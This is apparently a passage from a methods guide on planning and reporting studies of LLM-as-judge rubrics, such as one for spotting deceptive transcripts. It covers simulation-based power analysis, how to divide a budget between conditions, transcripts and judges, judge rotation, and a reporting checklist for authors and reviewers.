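Textbook formulas for statistical power rarely fit a design with crossed prompts, models and judges. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* notes that a well-known formula for crossed designs handles only one comparison between two levels, whereas a rubric study estimates slopes across many levels. The alternative is to simulate the study. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) describes how to generate artificial data sets with a known effect, analyze each one as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

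A rubric study should also simulate cases in which the rubric is useless but a fault makes it look good:

```
INPUTS
  variances of all terms in both equations, from a pilot
  smallest slope in ordinary conditions worth finding
  cost of a prompt, a transcript and a judge call

CASES
  1. real:    the trait affects the outcome everywhere
  2. none:    nothing connects rubric and outcome
  3. prompt:  designed prompts raise both, nothing else does
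  4. judge:   one impression enters both scores

FOR each affordable design (prompts, base models,
                            transcripts, judges):
  FOR each case:
    REPEAT 1,000 times:
      draw prompt, base-model and pairing effects
      draw each judge's strictness, overall and by condition
      draw the transcripts' traits, outcomes and rubric scores
      set aside the reserved conditions
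      choose items and settings on the other conditions
      run the planned test on the reserved conditions
      record the estimate, its interval and pass or fail
    calculate the share of passes
    calculate the share of intervals containing the true slope

KEEP designs that pass at least 80% of the time in case 1
     and at most 5% of the time in cases 2, 3 and 4
REPEAT with less favorable variances
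CHOOSE the cheapest design that still qualifies
```

Case 4 matters only if a judge scores the outcome. Case 3 is a demanding check on the analysis because a test that pools designed and ordinary conditions will often pass the rubric even though it predicts nothing in ordinary use.

Kumle and colleagues warn that published effects are often inflated and advise planning for the smallest effect that would matter. In their example, they reduce every coefficient by 15%. That is too little for a study with six conditions, where significant results can overstate the true correlation by much more. For a rubric, the smallest effect that would matter might be a slope of two more false reports per 100 for each extra warning sign. Kumle and colleagues also insist that the pilot data be independent of the main study, and that researchers use power calculations only to plan studies, not to interpret results.

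The pilot can be small, but it has to vary everything that will vary in the main study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends such a crossed pilot and found that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. A pilot with six prompts gives only a rough estimate of how much prompts differ, so the simulation should include less favorable values.

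### Where a fixed budget is best spent

The first choice is between more conditions and more transcripts in each. Suppose that a new condition costs *R* times as much as a transcript, because somebody has to write and check it. Let ρ be the share of the outcome's unexplained variance that lies between conditions. For a fixed budget, the slope between conditions is most precise with

$$n = \sqrt{R \times \frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}}$$

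transcripts per condition. If *R* is 20 and ρ is 0.2, this gives √80, or about nine. A budget worth 1,000 transcripts then pays for 34 conditions with nine transcripts each or 14 conditions with 50 each, and the first design has a standard error about a quarter smaller. Fifty transcripts per condition would be the best choice only if a new condition cost as much as 625 transcripts.

The formula ignores noise in the average rubric scores. This is reasonable for extreme prompts, whose averages are far apart, but not for ordinary ones. In the earlier example with ordinary models, 72% of the variance in averages over 50 transcripts reflected real differences, but with nine transcripts only 32% would. The coding study therefore uses twice as many transcripts for ordinary prompts as for designed ones, and a simulation might well show that more are needed.

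The next choice is how many judges to use. Anand calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls between MT-Bench questions and judges. For 120 calls, it was 30 questions and four judges, and for 1,080 it was 108 questions and ten judges. The best split never had the same judge score the same answer twice. Sunkavalli also found that repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but not more accurate.

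Messing reached a similar conclusion for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. But Messing was estimating the average safety score, and 43.8% of the variance in that estimate came from differences in how strict the judges were overall. These differences cancel in a rubric study if every judge scores every condition, so extra judges may help less there than Messing's figures suggest.

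A researcher who can collect only one rubric score per transcript can rotate the judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) assigned five judges in turn and proved that this balances out their average strictness without requiring more judge calls than a single judge would. When they ranked five chatbots using five judge calls per scenario, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of repetitions, compared with 20% for rotating judges. In a rubric study, the rotation must happen within each condition, or differences between judges will look like differences between conditions. Zhu and colleagues point out that rotation can't remove a bias the whole panel shares and doesn't fully cancel leanings that depend on the scenario.

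Better instructions can improve reliability more than extra judges. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.99, although that test included only 11 systems. This comparison method also introduced a new bias, since an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

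Some of the budget should go to human ratings, because none of these savings makes the judges' scores correct. On news summaries, Anand compared one judge scoring 10 articles with nine judges scoring 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Two cheap precautions protect the rest of the study's budget. The first is to rescore the same 20 or so transcripts at the start and end of the study. A similar check with 20 essays caught four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli examined. The second is to confirm that each repeated call generates a new answer. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier answers, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

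### What authors should report and reviewers should look for

| Item to report | Fault it exposes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of rubric scores in the study and among named ordinary models | Range enhancement | Nobody scored ordinary models |
| Numbers of prompts, base models and transcripts, and the unit of analysis | Transcripts counted as conditions | A tiny *p*-value from six prompts |
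| Correlations between and within conditions | A weak relation hidden by averaging | A single correlation, with no level given |
| Results without each condition, template or model family | One case producing the result | No plot of the conditions |
| Who wrote the prompts, and from what description | Circular conditions | Prompts that repeat the rubric's wording |
| Judge, version and instructions for each measure | Shared-judge variance | The same model scored both |
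| Same-judge and split-judge correlations for single transcripts | Judge effects hidden by averaging | A judge swap tested only on averages |
| Agreement with people or logs on ordinary transcripts | Errors common to all judges | Only agreement between judges |
| Every item, outcome, judge and cutoff tried | Uncounted tests | One item in the abstract, with no total |
| Reserved conditions, and the date the analysis became final | An item or setting chosen by luck | "Held-out" transcripts from the same prompts |
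| Gain over a simple predictor, and how common the outcome is | A redundant rubric or mostly false alarms | Only a correlation or an AUC |

A reviewer with time for only one request should ask for the correlation within ordinary conditions, with the outcome measured by a log or a separate judge. In the invented model, this correlation is 0.10 even when the correlation of averages is 0.96. A low value shows that the rubric can't pick out deceptive transcripts, though it may still compare models well.

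*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of this table with 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions cover the model's version and full prompt, every configuration tried, results that aren't averaged, and evidence of validity. They also cover whose values the scoring reflects and what harm a wrong result could do, which the table leaves out. But none of them directly addresses how many independent conditions the study had, how its spread compares with ordinary use, or whether the same judge measured the outcome. Researchers could answer all 45 and still report 0.96 for the rubric in the invented model.

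Chehbouni and colleagues also advise testing a judge on both a random sample of cases and deliberately difficult ones. This is a good way to find faults, but the mixture doesn't represent ordinary use, so researchers should report the judge's accuracy on the random sample separately.

Lin's checklist for psychological research with language models is closer to the statistical rows of the table. It covers the unit of analysis, the number of clusters, the intraclass correlations, the plan for multiple tests and the rule for when to stop collecting data. A rubric study should also report its stopping rule, because a researcher who adds prompts until the correlation becomes significant has run more tests than the report shows. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that authors state whether the model evaluated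 other models' output or labeled other text. A study that uses both designed transcripts and public conversations should state this for each part.

Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge agrees with trusted labels, in which direction it errs, and whether rewording its instructions changes its verdicts.

Anand audited papers that compared systems with a judge and found that fewer than one in four stated even whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once. Anand also advises benchmark designers to keep the test items on which systems differ most, because this makes the systems easier to tell apart. In a rubric study, however, choosing scenarios this way would widen the spread of scores beyond the ordinary range, so researchers should report how they chose the scenarios and include a random set for comparison.
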